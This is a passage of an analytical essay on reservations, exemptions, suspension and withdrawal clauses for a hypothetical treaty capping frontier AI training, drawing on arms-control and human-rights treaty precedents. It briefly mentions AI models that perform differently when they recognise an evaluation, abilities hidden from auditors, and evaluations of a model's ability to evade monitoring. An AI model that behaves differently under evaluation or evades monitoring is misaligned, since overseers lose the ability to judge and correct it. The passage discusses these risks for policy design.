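GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best perplexity of the four but only the third-best index score. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A treaty that had set a minimum perplexity just below GPT-4's would have allowed nearly everything the company released in that time, including the first reasoning models.

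Limits on future models may also have to bind every party alike. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap. They add that researchers would keep discovering and stockpiling better training methods while the cap held. Any developer that broke the limit could use them all at once, and a thief could use them sooner. An exemption therefore does more damage the longer a treaty lasts, because the jump available to the exempt party grows each year.

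Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect that a cap would slow development somewhat, that people would notice flagrant gaming, and that companies could improve the standard over time. This is a good argument for a voluntary standard, which companies can revise quickly, but a weaker one for a treaty, which is harder to change.

### Why a ban on reservations cannot rescue a weak measure

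Suppose the hypothetical inspection treaty also obliges parties to stop anyone from training a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70, and forbids reservations to that duty. Arcadia wants its army to have a better model. It could refuse to join, or join and break the treaty, but it finds it easier to join without a reservation and report a score of 0.71 after its developer adjusts how the model handles one token.

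The other parties would have been better off if Arcadia had made an open reservation, because Belmark could then have objected, claimed the same exemption or stayed out of the treaty. With a doctored score, Arcadia appears to Belmark to be complying. If the measure is easy to game, a ban on reservations may do little more than hide the exemption.

The ban is worth having once the measure is sound, so the measure should be fixed first. To address the criticisms, inspectors rather than developers should choose the test passage, keep it secret until they use it, and score it per character. According to Larsen and colleagues, auditors would also have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. A treaty that grants "access to data centres" without mentioning code would let them count chips but not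 make these checks.

The limit should also not depend on perplexity alone. Anthropic favours using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but the treaty must then say whether a model breaks the limit when it crosses any of them, which is the safer rule, or only when it crosses all of them. Behavioural tests could also mislead, because a model could perform differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising this.

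At the pace of 2022 to 2025, a model would have taken about eleven months to move from 0.70 to 0.68, but at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would take less than seven weeks. No conference of states could renegotiate an article that fast, so the practical arrangement is to put the duty in an article and the figures and test methods in an annex that a technical body can revise.

Because of that arrangement, the drafter has to make the reservations clause prohibit reservations to the annex as well as the article. If the clause covers only the article, Arcadia can accept the limit in full but make a reservation to the annex, keeping the right to measure its models with its own test.

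## Choosing between a full ban, a protected core and silence

A drafter who knows which commitments are central has four main options for the clause that protects them. The sample wording below is for a hypothetical AI treaty in which Article 1 defines terms, Article 4 limits training, Article 5 admits inspectors, Article 14 lets parties sue each other at the International Court of Justice, and Annex A holds the figures and test methods for the limit.

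| Option | Sample clause | Reservation to the training limit | Reservation to the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | "No party may make a reservation to this Treaty or its annexes." | Void | Void |
| Protected core | "No party may make a reservation to Articles 1, 4 or 5 or to Annex A. A party may make a reservation to any other provision if it is compatible with the Treaty's object and purpose." | Void | Allowed if compatible; others may object |
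| Closed list | "On joining, a state may declare that Article 14 does not bind it. It may make no other reservation." | Void | Allowed, whatever other parties think |
| Silence | None | Depends on the object and purpose | Probably allowed; others may object |

A full ban is the easiest option to apply, but a state that accepts the limit and the inspectors and objects only to the Court must either accept Article 14 or stay out of the treaty.

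In 1956 Yugoslavia proposed a protected core but left the list of articles blank. Such a list is hard to get right. If the drafter lists Articles 4 and 5 but forgets Article 1, which defines "frontier model", Arcadia could accept the limit and the inspectors in full, then make a reservation to Article 1 that excludes models trained by its armed forces from the definition. The other parties could reply that this is really a reservation to Article 4, or that it defeats the treaty's purpose, but the clause was meant to prevent that argument. The list therefore has to include definitions as well as the annex.

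A closed list gives the reserving state more certainty. Because the treaty authorises the reservation, Arcadia could refuse the Court's jurisdiction and every other party would still regard it as a full party. These clauses often use the word "declaration", but the International Law Commission counts such declarations as reservations.

The treaty on new plant varieties, as revised in 1991, permits only the reservations it lists. The Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committee* (1998) reproduces the one that the United States made under Article 35(2). The United States kept an existing law that protects asexually reproduced plants, such as those grown from cuttings, under a different kind of legal title, and accepted the rest of the treaty. Negotiators who write such a list must learn what each state cannot accept before they finish the text. That is feasible for an AI treaty, since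 few states have frontier developers.

If a treaty is silent on reservations, the Vienna Convention's default rules apply. Opinio Juris' *The Oxford Guide to Treaties Symposium* (2012) agrees with Edward Swaine, an American law professor, that the rules on objections "leave much to be desired" in clarity and certainty.

The uncertainty can last for decades, as it has with the Genocide Convention. *From Rwanda to Sudan* (Orakhelashvili, 2025) describes how international lawyers were still debating reservations to Article IX in March 2025, 74 years after the Court's opinion on the convention. Sudan had just sued the United Arab Emirates, which had made such a reservation. That May the Court removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven, because the reservation left it without jurisdiction.

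### Four treaties that chose differently

| Treaty | Clause | Parties | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987, on the ozone layer | Full ban | 198 | Party | Party |
| Rome Statute, 1998, on the International Criminal Court | Full ban | About 125 | Not a party | Not a party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No reservations to the articles; compatible ones to the annexes | 193 | Party, with a condition on an annex | Party |
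| Convention on discrimination against women, 1979 | Compatible reservations allowed; states may opt out of the World Court | 189 | Signed but never ratified | Party, without the World Court |

Of the two treaties with full bans, one has the most parties of any treaty compared here and the other has the fewest. Their clauses are worded almost identically, so something else must explain the difference.

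The Montreal Protocol encourages countries to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties and by giving poorer countries extra time and money to replace those chemicals. Environmental treaties in general attract more parties when they offer assistance. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries from joining.

States gained much less from the Rome Statute and had to accept more, since the new court could try their soldiers and leaders. The United States and China objected to the court's jurisdiction over their nationals. A reservation that met that objection would have left little of the treaty in force for them, so the ban on reservations probably reduced participation less than the membership figures suggest.

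The Rome Statute bans reservations, but Article 124 let a new party refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and France and Colombia used it. Uruguay instead made an "interpretative declaration" that it would apply the treaty in accordance with its constitution. Germany, Finland and several other parties objected that this was a forbidden reservation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for AI, because it lets international inspectors into private industry to inspect technology with mostly peaceful uses. *Article XXII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reads: "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." States may make reservations to the annexes only if the reservations are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

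Unlike the protected core in the sample clause above, the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the annex that holds its inspection procedures open to reservations. The United States made use of this, joining on the condition that inspectors send no sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The United Nations' depositary record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, includes this condition and lists no objection from any other party.

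It is debatable whether that condition is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Inspectors can still take samples, but they can test them only in laboratories that the inspected government hosts. A state in an AI treaty might similarly admit inspectors but forbid them to take a copy of any model out of the country. This would do little harm if inspectors could run every test on site, on machines they trusted, but a lot of harm otherwise. The negotiators should settle the question in Annex A.

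Of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, 21 have statements on file, and only the American statement plainly claims a duty different from the one in the treaty. Thirteen are nearly identical notes from European governments about their obligations under European Community law. Iran reserved a "right to withdraw" if, among other things, parties did not receive equal treatment. Syria attached a sentence about Israel much like Bahrain's.

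The reservations clause in the convention on discrimination against women has almost the same effect as silence, because it repeats the default rule that reservations must be compatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Dozens of states have made reservations to the convention. Saudi Arabia declared in its reservation that it need not observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. About a dozen European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia is still a party. The United States has not joined, even though it could make reservations. In 1994 a Senate committee approved the treaty with four reservations, but the full Senate never voted on it.

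### How the United States and China use reservations

An American president can ratify a treaty only with the Senate's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, not on the treaty itself, and the resolution needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it.

Some of those 34 might accept most of a treaty but not all of it. The Senate could in theory amend the text, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) points out that the president would then have to reopen negotiations with the other parties, which is seldom practical when there are many. A reservation changes American obligations without changing the text. The Senate has attached conditions to treaties since 1795, when it accepted a commercial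 treaty with Britain on condition that one article on trade with the West Indies be suspended. Today it often attaches reservations that exempt the United States from articles sending disputes to international tribunals.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). If eight supporters had voted no, the treaty would have failed. Supporters won approval partly by accepting a long list of conditions. The Senate adopted 28 of them together, according to the Congressional Record.

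The first of these was a protest against the reservations clause. The U.S. Senate's resolution (1997) required the president to certify that the United States had told every other party that the Senate reserved its constitutional right to consent subject to reservations, "notwithstanding Article XXII of the Convention". Clinton (1997) certified this the next day in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

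This changed nothing in international law. A state cannot change a treaty by announcing what its constitution allows, and the Senate only claimed a right to make reservations to the articles, and did not make any.

The other conditions show what a legislature does when it cannot use reservations. One requires the president to certify every year that the treaty is not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. Another sends every amendment back to the Senate. Senators might well ask for a similar annual certificate that a training limit is not harming American AI companies. A ban on reservations would not prevent this, because such a condition binds the president and does not change the country's duties to other states. A third condition could lead the United States to breach those duties. It forbids payments under the treaty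 unless Congress appropriates the money, which Congress could fail to do.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has also objected to limits on reservations in milder treaties. In its report on the *United Nations Convention to Combat Desertification in Countries Experiencing Drought* (2000), which has a full ban, the committee complained that the clause had "the effect of inhibiting the Senate" in its constitutional duty and said that it set no precedent. It still recommended ratification, with five "understandings". The Congressional Record shows that the committee had made the same complaint in 1998 about the closed list in the plant treaty and a "limited reservations" clause in a trademark treaty.

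So the committee dislikes a closed list about as much as a full ban. The United States later ratified all three treaties, but they are weak evidence about an AI treaty because they required so little of the country. The president had assured the committee that existing law and aid programmes already met the American obligations on desertification, but nobody could give that assurance about a limit on AI training.

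China's reservations follow a more consistent pattern. It has refused the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention and the conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women and torture. Under the torture convention, it also rejected the committee's power to start inquiries. China has never joined the 1956 Slavery Convention, whose Article 9 would have ruled out such reservations, but there is no evidence that Article 9 is the reason.

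The United States is hardly more willing to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Its reservation to the Genocide Convention requires its specific consent before any dispute involving it goes to the Court. The two countries with the leading AI developers would therefore probably refuse Article 14 of the hypothetical treaty.

Because the 1956 convention banned reservations, the Soviet Union had to accept a very similar clause. But a lawsuit over a secretly trained military model would worry a government far more than one over slavery. A drafter who insists on the Court's jurisdiction could lose the treaty's most important members over a secondary clause.

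China's record on inspections is more encouraging. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and again when it ratified it, China warned other parties not to abuse challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another. In 1997 it said it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security. China might use such language to justify turning an inspector away. But like the United States, it accepted the convention's articles without a reservation, and those articles include the duty to admit inspectors. Both countries have thus joined a treaty with intrusive inspections and a protected core.

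### The case for allowing reservations

The need for a two-thirds vote in the US Senate is a serious argument for allowing some reservations. If a reservation on a secondary point wins over the last few senators, the treaty loses very little and gains a country where many of the world's most capable AI models are trained.

Helfer makes a more general argument in *Flexibility in International Agreements* about "deep" agreements, which require states to change their behaviour a great deal. States cannot know how such an agreement will turn out or how a tribunal will read it. He compares reservations, escape clauses and withdrawal rights to insurance policies. They encourage cautious states to join, and a state that can adjust its commitment is less likely to break it. An AI treaty seems to fit this description well, since a government signing in 2026 can barely guess what models will do in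 2030.

According to Opinio Juris' *Swaine on Treaty Reservations* (2006), Swaine's central thesis is that reservations benefit the states that *don't* make them. Reservations allow willing states to agree to a stricter rule and let a reluctant state exempt itself, rather than having to write every rule so that the most reluctant state can accept it. A state that makes a reservation also tells the other parties, publicly and with little effort, where it does not intend to comply.

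The 1956 Convention may support his view. If states had been able to make reservations against searches of their ships, Britain might have found it easier to win the right to search the ships of the other states.

States can withdraw their reservations later, as the Soviet Union and Rwanda did with theirs to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A state that joins with a reservation hears complaints about it from the other parties at their meetings, and a later government can withdraw it by letter.

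A full ban might also keep out a state that would have complied with the treaty while letting in one that will not. *Avoiding Obligation*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that governments make reservations to human rights treaties to avoid duties that would have real consequences. Those consequences depend on what a country's law already requires and on whether its courts are likely to enforce the treaty. If so, a government with strong courts has more reason to want a reservation than one that expects to ignore the treaty.

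These arguments work best for duties that each state can perform or neglect without much affecting the others, and are weaker for a training limit. Helfer himself warns that states take advantage of flexibility that is too easy to use, and that those that would have cooperated invest less in complying because they expect others to escape their obligations. In a race to build better models, the most reluctant state may also be the one leading. A stricter rule for everyone else would then only hold back its rivals, who will not agree to it.

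Reciprocity would not reliably deter reservations to a limit on AI training. In *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)*, Parisi and Ševčenko argue that reciprocity normally restrains reservations but fails for human rights treaties, where express bans make more sense. A training limit has a different problem, because the other states would be eager to be released from it. If one state reserves against the limit, reciprocity spreads the exemption until no state is limited. That might deter a country that expects to lose the AI race, but not one that expects to win.

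### Whether bans cost members or weaken duties

Nobody seems to have measured how many members a treaty loses by banning reservations. This would be hard to measure because drafters do not choose their clauses at random. They may ban reservations when states already agree, as they largely did on ozone by the time the Montreal Protocol had gained most of its members, or when the duties are too loose for any state to mind. In both cases the treaty would attract many parties, and a simple comparison would make the ban look harmless. Drafters may also ban reservations when the duties are so sensitive that any exception would be fatal to the treaty. The ban would then appear to keep many states out, even if they were staying away because of the duties themselves.

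Trends over time can mislead in the same way. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) counts 105 multilateral treaties that the United States joined in the 1990s and 62 from 2000 to 2009. If full bans became more common over those years, a careless researcher would blame them for a decline that had other causes.

The evidence on whether bans make duties shallower has similar gaps. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The human rights agreements were more often imprecise and also had more reservations. Only about 1% of the economic agreements had reservations when they entered into force.

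In Swaine's theory, reservations let negotiators write more precise rules. The agreements with the most reservations are also the vaguest, which fits poorly with the theory but does not refute it, because those agreements might have been vaguer still under a ban. Koremenos suggests that states may choose both vague terms and reservations deliberately, because they expect these agreements to influence their behaviour and want some flexibility. If a treaty's subject produces both, changing only the reservations clause might not affect how precise the duties are. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention at least show that a treaty can restrict reservations tightly, state precise duties and still attract nearly every country.

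Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) compared different ways of letting states vary their commitments. It found that the way a treaty presents the choice affects what states choose, in ways that rational-choice theory does not explain. According to the summary in Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, only a small percentage of states opted in to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction when a treaty asked them to, whereas 80% stayed bound when a treaty bound them unless they opted out. Under the UN climate convention, only the Netherlands had opted in.

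The two designs offer the same legal choice, and a government needs to file only one document to get whichever result it wants. Galbraith points to behavioural economics, in which people tend to stick with the default. Part of the gap could also arise because negotiators who know that states dislike the Court may be more likely to write an opt-in clause, and those states would have refused the Court's jurisdiction however the clause was written. Hyvarinen reports that the pattern strongly suggests a framing effect even after allowing for other factors. The gap is so wide that this kind of selection would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

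For an AI treaty, this favours binding states to Article 14 unless they opt out, rather than asking them to opt in. But the 80% of states that remain bound may account for far less than 80% of frontier AI development. If the other 20% included the two countries with the leading developers, the Court would have jurisdiction mainly over states that train no frontier models.

A ban may also attract members. A government that fears being the only one to restrain its developers may be more willing to join if it knows its rivals cannot reserve against the limit. Research on flexibility covers this effect less than the opposite one, perhaps because so much of it concerns human rights, where one state's exemption does little harm to the others.

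### A worked example

Suppose five states hold all the computing power capable of training frontier models. Arcadia has 45%, Belmark 30%, Corvia and Dorn 10% each, and Estoria 5%. The drafter wants the training limit to cover as much of that computing power as possible.

| Clause | Who joins | Computing under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Everyone except Arcadia | 55% |
| Silence | Everyone, but Arcadia and Belmark reserve against the limit | 25% |
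| Protected core | Everyone except Corvia | 90% |
| Protected core | Everyone except Arcadia | 55% |

Corvia could refuse a protected core but accept a full ban, which demands more of it, if it is a small state that relies on the Court for protection. Under a full ban, Arcadia has to accept the Court if it joins. Under a protected core, Arcadia can join and refuse the Court, and Corvia may decide that the treaty is no longer worth having. If Arcadia stays out altogether, Corvia has no such complaint and joins, as in the last row.

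The protected core looks best in the table only because the third row assumes that Arcadia joins. The result depends on what Arcadia objects to. If it objects to the Court, it joins under a protected core but may not under a full ban. If it objects to the limit, it joins under neither clause, and the limit covers 55% either way. Silence would do best if Arcadia and Belmark reserved only against the Court, since the limit would then cover 100%. The table's 25% for silence comes from assuming that they reserve against the limit itself.

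A drafter who is unsure can work with probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that Arcadia refuses a full ban, *q* the chance that it refuses a protected core, and *r* the chance that it and Belmark both reserve against the limit if the treaty is silent. Assume that there are no other outcomes than the ones described, with everyone covered when nobody refuses the ban or reserves against the limit. Average coverage is then:

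- full ban: 100 − 45*p*
- protected core: 90 − 35*q*
- silence: 100 − 75*r*

If *p* is 50%, the full ban covers 77.5% on average. The protected core does better only if *q* is below about 36%, so letting Arcadia refuse the Court is worth losing Corvia only if it cuts the chance of losing Arcadia from one in two to roughly one in three. Silence does badly if the two largest states are likely to exempt themselves. Once *r* exceeds 60%, its average coverage falls below 55%, which is what the full ban covers in its worst case.

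These figures assume that the other states stay in without Arcadia. Belmark might leave too, because its developers would be held back while Arcadia's were free. This is the case in which a single exemption undoes the limit. If Belmark does leave, coverage drops to 25%, so keeping Arcadia is worth more. With *p* still at 50%, coverage under the full ban averages 62.5%, and the protected core does better whenever *q* is below about 42%.

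All of this changes if developers can move their training to an exempt state. Suppose that, without a treaty, developers would use 20 of every 100 units of computing to train models above the limit, with the same share in each of the five states. If only Corvia is exempt, 2 of those units are in Corvia and the treaty stops the other 18, a cut of 90%. If developers then move 6 of the 18 to data centres in Corvia, training above the limit rises to 8 units and the cut shrinks to 60%. Even if Corvia used all 10 of its units for this training, the cut would still be 50%, though it could shrink further if Corvia imported more chips.

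Arcadia has 45 units. If Arcadia is the exempt state, it has room for all 20, and the treaty may stop nothing.

When training moves this freely, the protected core loses its advantage. It stops half of the training above the limit if Arcadia joins and Corvia stays out, and none if Arcadia stays out. A full ban stops all of that training if Arcadia joins and none otherwise. At *p* = 50%, the ban therefore stops half on average, and the protected core matches that only if Arcadia is certain to accept it.

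Even a 90% cut could give false reassurance. If training one model above the limit takes 4 units, Estoria could host the training with its 5 units. The developer could then copy the model anywhere with enough chips to run it.

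## Other ways out of a treaty and how to limit them

A reservations clause controls only what a state excludes when it joins. A party can also present an exclusion as an interpretation, use an option or exception in the treaty, rely on vague wording, suspend its duties, or leave.

Most of these ways out exist in the first treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 34 of the convention lets a federal state make one particular reservation and bans all others: "No other reservation may be made in respect of this Convention."

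The convention is not yet in force. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministers' meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

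### Declarations that act as reservations

Arcadia, the hypothetical country with military data centres, called its exemption for them an "understanding". Other parties can easily find such a statement in the depositary's public record, but its effect may be unclear.

The statement the EU made when it ratified the AI convention is a mild example. Article 3 obliges each party to address the risks that private companies create at any stage of an AI system's life, and to declare how it will do so. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles, through its AI Act, to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. This wording leaves out companies that only develop AI systems. If the EU meant to exclude those companies, it narrowed its duty, which Article 34 forbids. More likely it was describing its main statute, as Article 3 requires,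 and it added that other EU laws may also apply. No state has objected.

A drafter can copy the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which bans most reservations and permits declarations only if they do not purport to exclude or modify a duty. An AI treaty could also state what happens when a declaration breaks this rule: "A declaration that purports to exclude or modify a party's duties has no effect, and the party is bound without it." That would settle in advance whether Arcadia remains a party if its exemption is invalid, a question that has divided governments over the Genocide Convention.

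Some governments will hesitate to ratify on these terms, since a parliament that approved the treaty only because of the declaration would find its country bound to something it had refused. Banning all declarations would do more harm and bring little benefit, because an honest one lets the other parties know early that a phrase is unclear. The US Senate would also object to losing its "understandings".

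### Choices of scope

The AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party can choose either to apply the convention's main chapters or to take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's object and purpose.

Norway chose to apply the main chapters, while Ukraine chose other measures. Both choices are public, but Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no measures, so readers learn almost nothing from it about what companies there will have to do.

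This choice gives states more freedom than a reservation in one respect, because Article 3 allows parties to amend their declarations "at any time", while a state ordinarily cannot add a reservation after it has joined. Norway could switch to other appropriate measures next year by sending a letter. The reservations clause would not prevent this, because the International Law Commission does not count a choice between options that a treaty offers as a reservation.

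The convention permits only one reservation, which is for federal states. A federal government that makes it is still bound itself. But where a duty falls within the powers of the country's constituent states, and the national constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government need only inform those states, give a "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. For example, if a duty on AI developers fell to California, the US government could comply by writing to the state's government. The United States, Canada and Switzerland have all signed the convention. None has made this reservation so far, but each could still do so when it ratifies.

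The convention also lets a state specify the territories to which it applies, a looser rule than Article 12 of the 1956 Convention. Ukraine has excluded the land Russia occupies until Ukraine regains control, which seems reasonable, since it can't inspect anything there. The same clause would let another state leave out an island with cheap power and a large data centre.

A treaty that limits AI training should give parties no choice about where or to whom the limit applies: "Each party shall apply Article 4 to every person and body, public or private, in all territory under its control." The 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights similarly extends to all parts of federal states without exception. Such a rule may keep out a federal state whose constitution really does prevent the central government from complying. A less demanding option is a ratchet, which lets parties amend a declaration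 only to accept more obligations. It requires nothing extra of a government when it joins, and it would have closed the worst gap in Article 3.

### National security exceptions

Under Article 3 of the AI convention, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect "its national security interests", as long as they respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence without that condition. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

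The exclusion for research may matter most to frontier developers, because a model in training is not yet available to anyone. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that the model had never become available. The exclusion is tolerable in a convention about how AI affects people's rights, but a safety treaty that copied it would not cover training, which is when a training limit has to apply.

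Under such a treaty, Arcadia would not need a reservation. It could treat its military data centres as a matter of defence without telling the other parties. The convention also names no one to decide whether an activity really protects national security, so in practice each government decides for itself. Belmark might learn Arcadia's view only when Arcadia's guards turned inspectors away.

The parties to the 1997 landmine treaty, by contrast, undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, wording that comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a statement to the treaty's parties, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recalls that one proposal in the 1997 negotiations would have let a state use mines temporarily, for national security, in a conflict with a non-party or an armed group (ICBL, 2025). The overwhelming majority of states rejected it.

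The wide membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments will sometimes accept an absolute rule. But most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, and governments today expect a great deal from AI. An absolute limit on AI training would probably deter more governments from joining than the chemical weapons ban did.

A compromise is to exempt military sites from some inspection requirements but not from the limit. Arcadia would have to declare each site and admit a small vetted team, which would run the tests on a sealed machine and take away only the score. Arcadia's generals would still worry about spies, and the inspectors would learn less than they would at a civilian laboratory. But unlike under a general exception, the other parties would know which sites Arcadia treats as military.

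### Vague and progressive wording

Article 5 of the AI convention requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency. Parties carry out all the principles "in a manner appropriate" to their own legal systems. A government that passed a weak law could claim that it had sought to ensure the required outcome and that its measures were adequate, much as the word "progressively" in the 1956 Slavery Convention excused long delays in ending debt bondage.

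This kind of escape doesn't appear in the depositary's record, so somebody has to compare what a party did with what it promised. The AI convention makes it easier to detect than the 1956 convention does, because parties must report to a conference within two years of joining and set up independent oversight at home. But parties to the AI convention must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, so neither side can get a binding ruling unless the other agrees.

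Drafters can replace the adjectives with a date, a figure and a named authority. For example, a clause could read, "By 31 December 2028 each party shall make it a crime to train a model beyond the limit in Annex A." If some states need longer, the treaty can give them a later date or a series of milestones, and treat a missed milestone as a breach. Milestones make a gradual duty much harder to evade.

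Precision has two drawbacks. Some governments that would accept "adequate" will not accept a number, and numbers go out of date. Outdated numbers would be a severe problem under the AI convention's rules, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Putting the numbers in a revisable annex avoids this problem.

### Suspension

A state can withdraw from a treaty or suspend it, which means it stops performing its duties for a time but remains a party. In June 2025 Ukraine's president said he had signed a decree to leave the landmine treaty because Russia was using mines extensively, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends, so leaving would not have freed Ukraine's army to use landmines during the war.

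Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025, the day before the depositary received its notice. The one-sentence notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention and gives no reasons.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out and disputes the reasons given in a draft Ukrainian law for suspending the treaty. The suspension would last until the war ended. Ukraine cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It said that it had relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum when it joined the treaty, because Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in the memorandum not to use force against it, and that it could not have foreseen the invasion.

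Human Rights Watch answered that Ukraine could have foreseen a war of some kind and had accepted a treaty written for wars. It added that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, was more sympathetic to Ukraine in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He thinks the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. He also considers the treaty primarily a disarmament agreement, for which war might count as a fundamental change, but he doubts that this argument works for the ban on *using* mines. He notes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force.

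Ukraine seems to fail even Kolb's test. If the campaign's account of the 1997 negotiations is right, the negotiators discussed a party fighting a non-party and refused to make an exception for it, so they foresaw a situation like Ukraine's.

Kolb reaches a similar practical result with a different argument. He argues that a state that may withdraw may also take the milder step of suspending, but only on the same conditions. Ukraine's suspension would then take effect when the war ends, and by then Ukraine will no longer need it. He also points out that the Vienna Convention requires a procedure involving the other parties, who ordinarily have at least three months to object. Ukraine did not wait for them.

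Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October 2025 to Ukraine's claim to have suspended the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Norway objected on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December, according to the convention's *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the parties. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine, and France, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom also sent communications or made statements. The meeting then affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". A year later, Ukraine still maintains that it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

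The campaign also argued that a suspension could amount to a forbidden reservation. The effect would be the same, since Ukraine would remain a party without being bound by the main duty. The legal argument is weaker, because states make reservations when they join a treaty and Ukraine had already been a party for years. A drafter who wants to forbid suspension should therefore do so explicitly rather than rely on the reservations clause.

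A total prohibition might go too far for AI. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. Breaching a training limit would have that effect. If inspectors caught Arcadia training beyond the limit, Belmark would not want to keep restraining its own developers during the legal dispute.

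The treaty could permit suspension only if the inspectorate has found that another party exceeded the limit. The suspension could last six months at a time and cover only the limit, so that inspectors stayed in the suspending state too. Governments would then put pressure on the inspectors, because so much would depend on their findings. The rule would also not help a state in Ukraine's position, whose rival never joined the treaty.

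### Withdrawal from the landmine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would recommend leaving the Mine Ban Treaty (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland joined them. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The depositary published four governments' reasons for withdrawing from the mine ban treaty in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025). VOV World's *Three Baltic states withdraw from mine ban treaty* quotes Lithuania's defence minister.

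| State | Notice given | Took effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Needs the widest freedom of action against a threat from Russia |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Nothing else can replace what mines add to its defences |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Stronger deterrence and defence |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Must be ready for a long, large-scale war |
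| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit a "military asymmetry" |

The five left because of Russia, which never joined, and none of them complained that another party had cheated. Latvia pointed out that it had complied with the treaty for twenty years and had finished destroying its stockpile in 2010. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, saying that the stigma around mines was important, but its border is short and in the remote Arctic.

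The other parties had no legal ground to object, since Article 20 gave all five states the right to leave. The December 2025 meeting noted the exits "with regret" and recorded members' concerns.

It is too early to measure the effects of the withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the first withdrawals took effect only in the last week of that year. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025), published in July, cites an earlier Reuters report that Finland and Lithuania were set to start making mines.

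Because the treaty banned reservations, a government that wanted mines only along its eastern border had to give up the whole treaty, including the duties to clear mined land and help victims. Allowing reservations would hardly have helped, though, because by 2025 it was too late for any of the five to add one.

### Whether a treaty can do without exits

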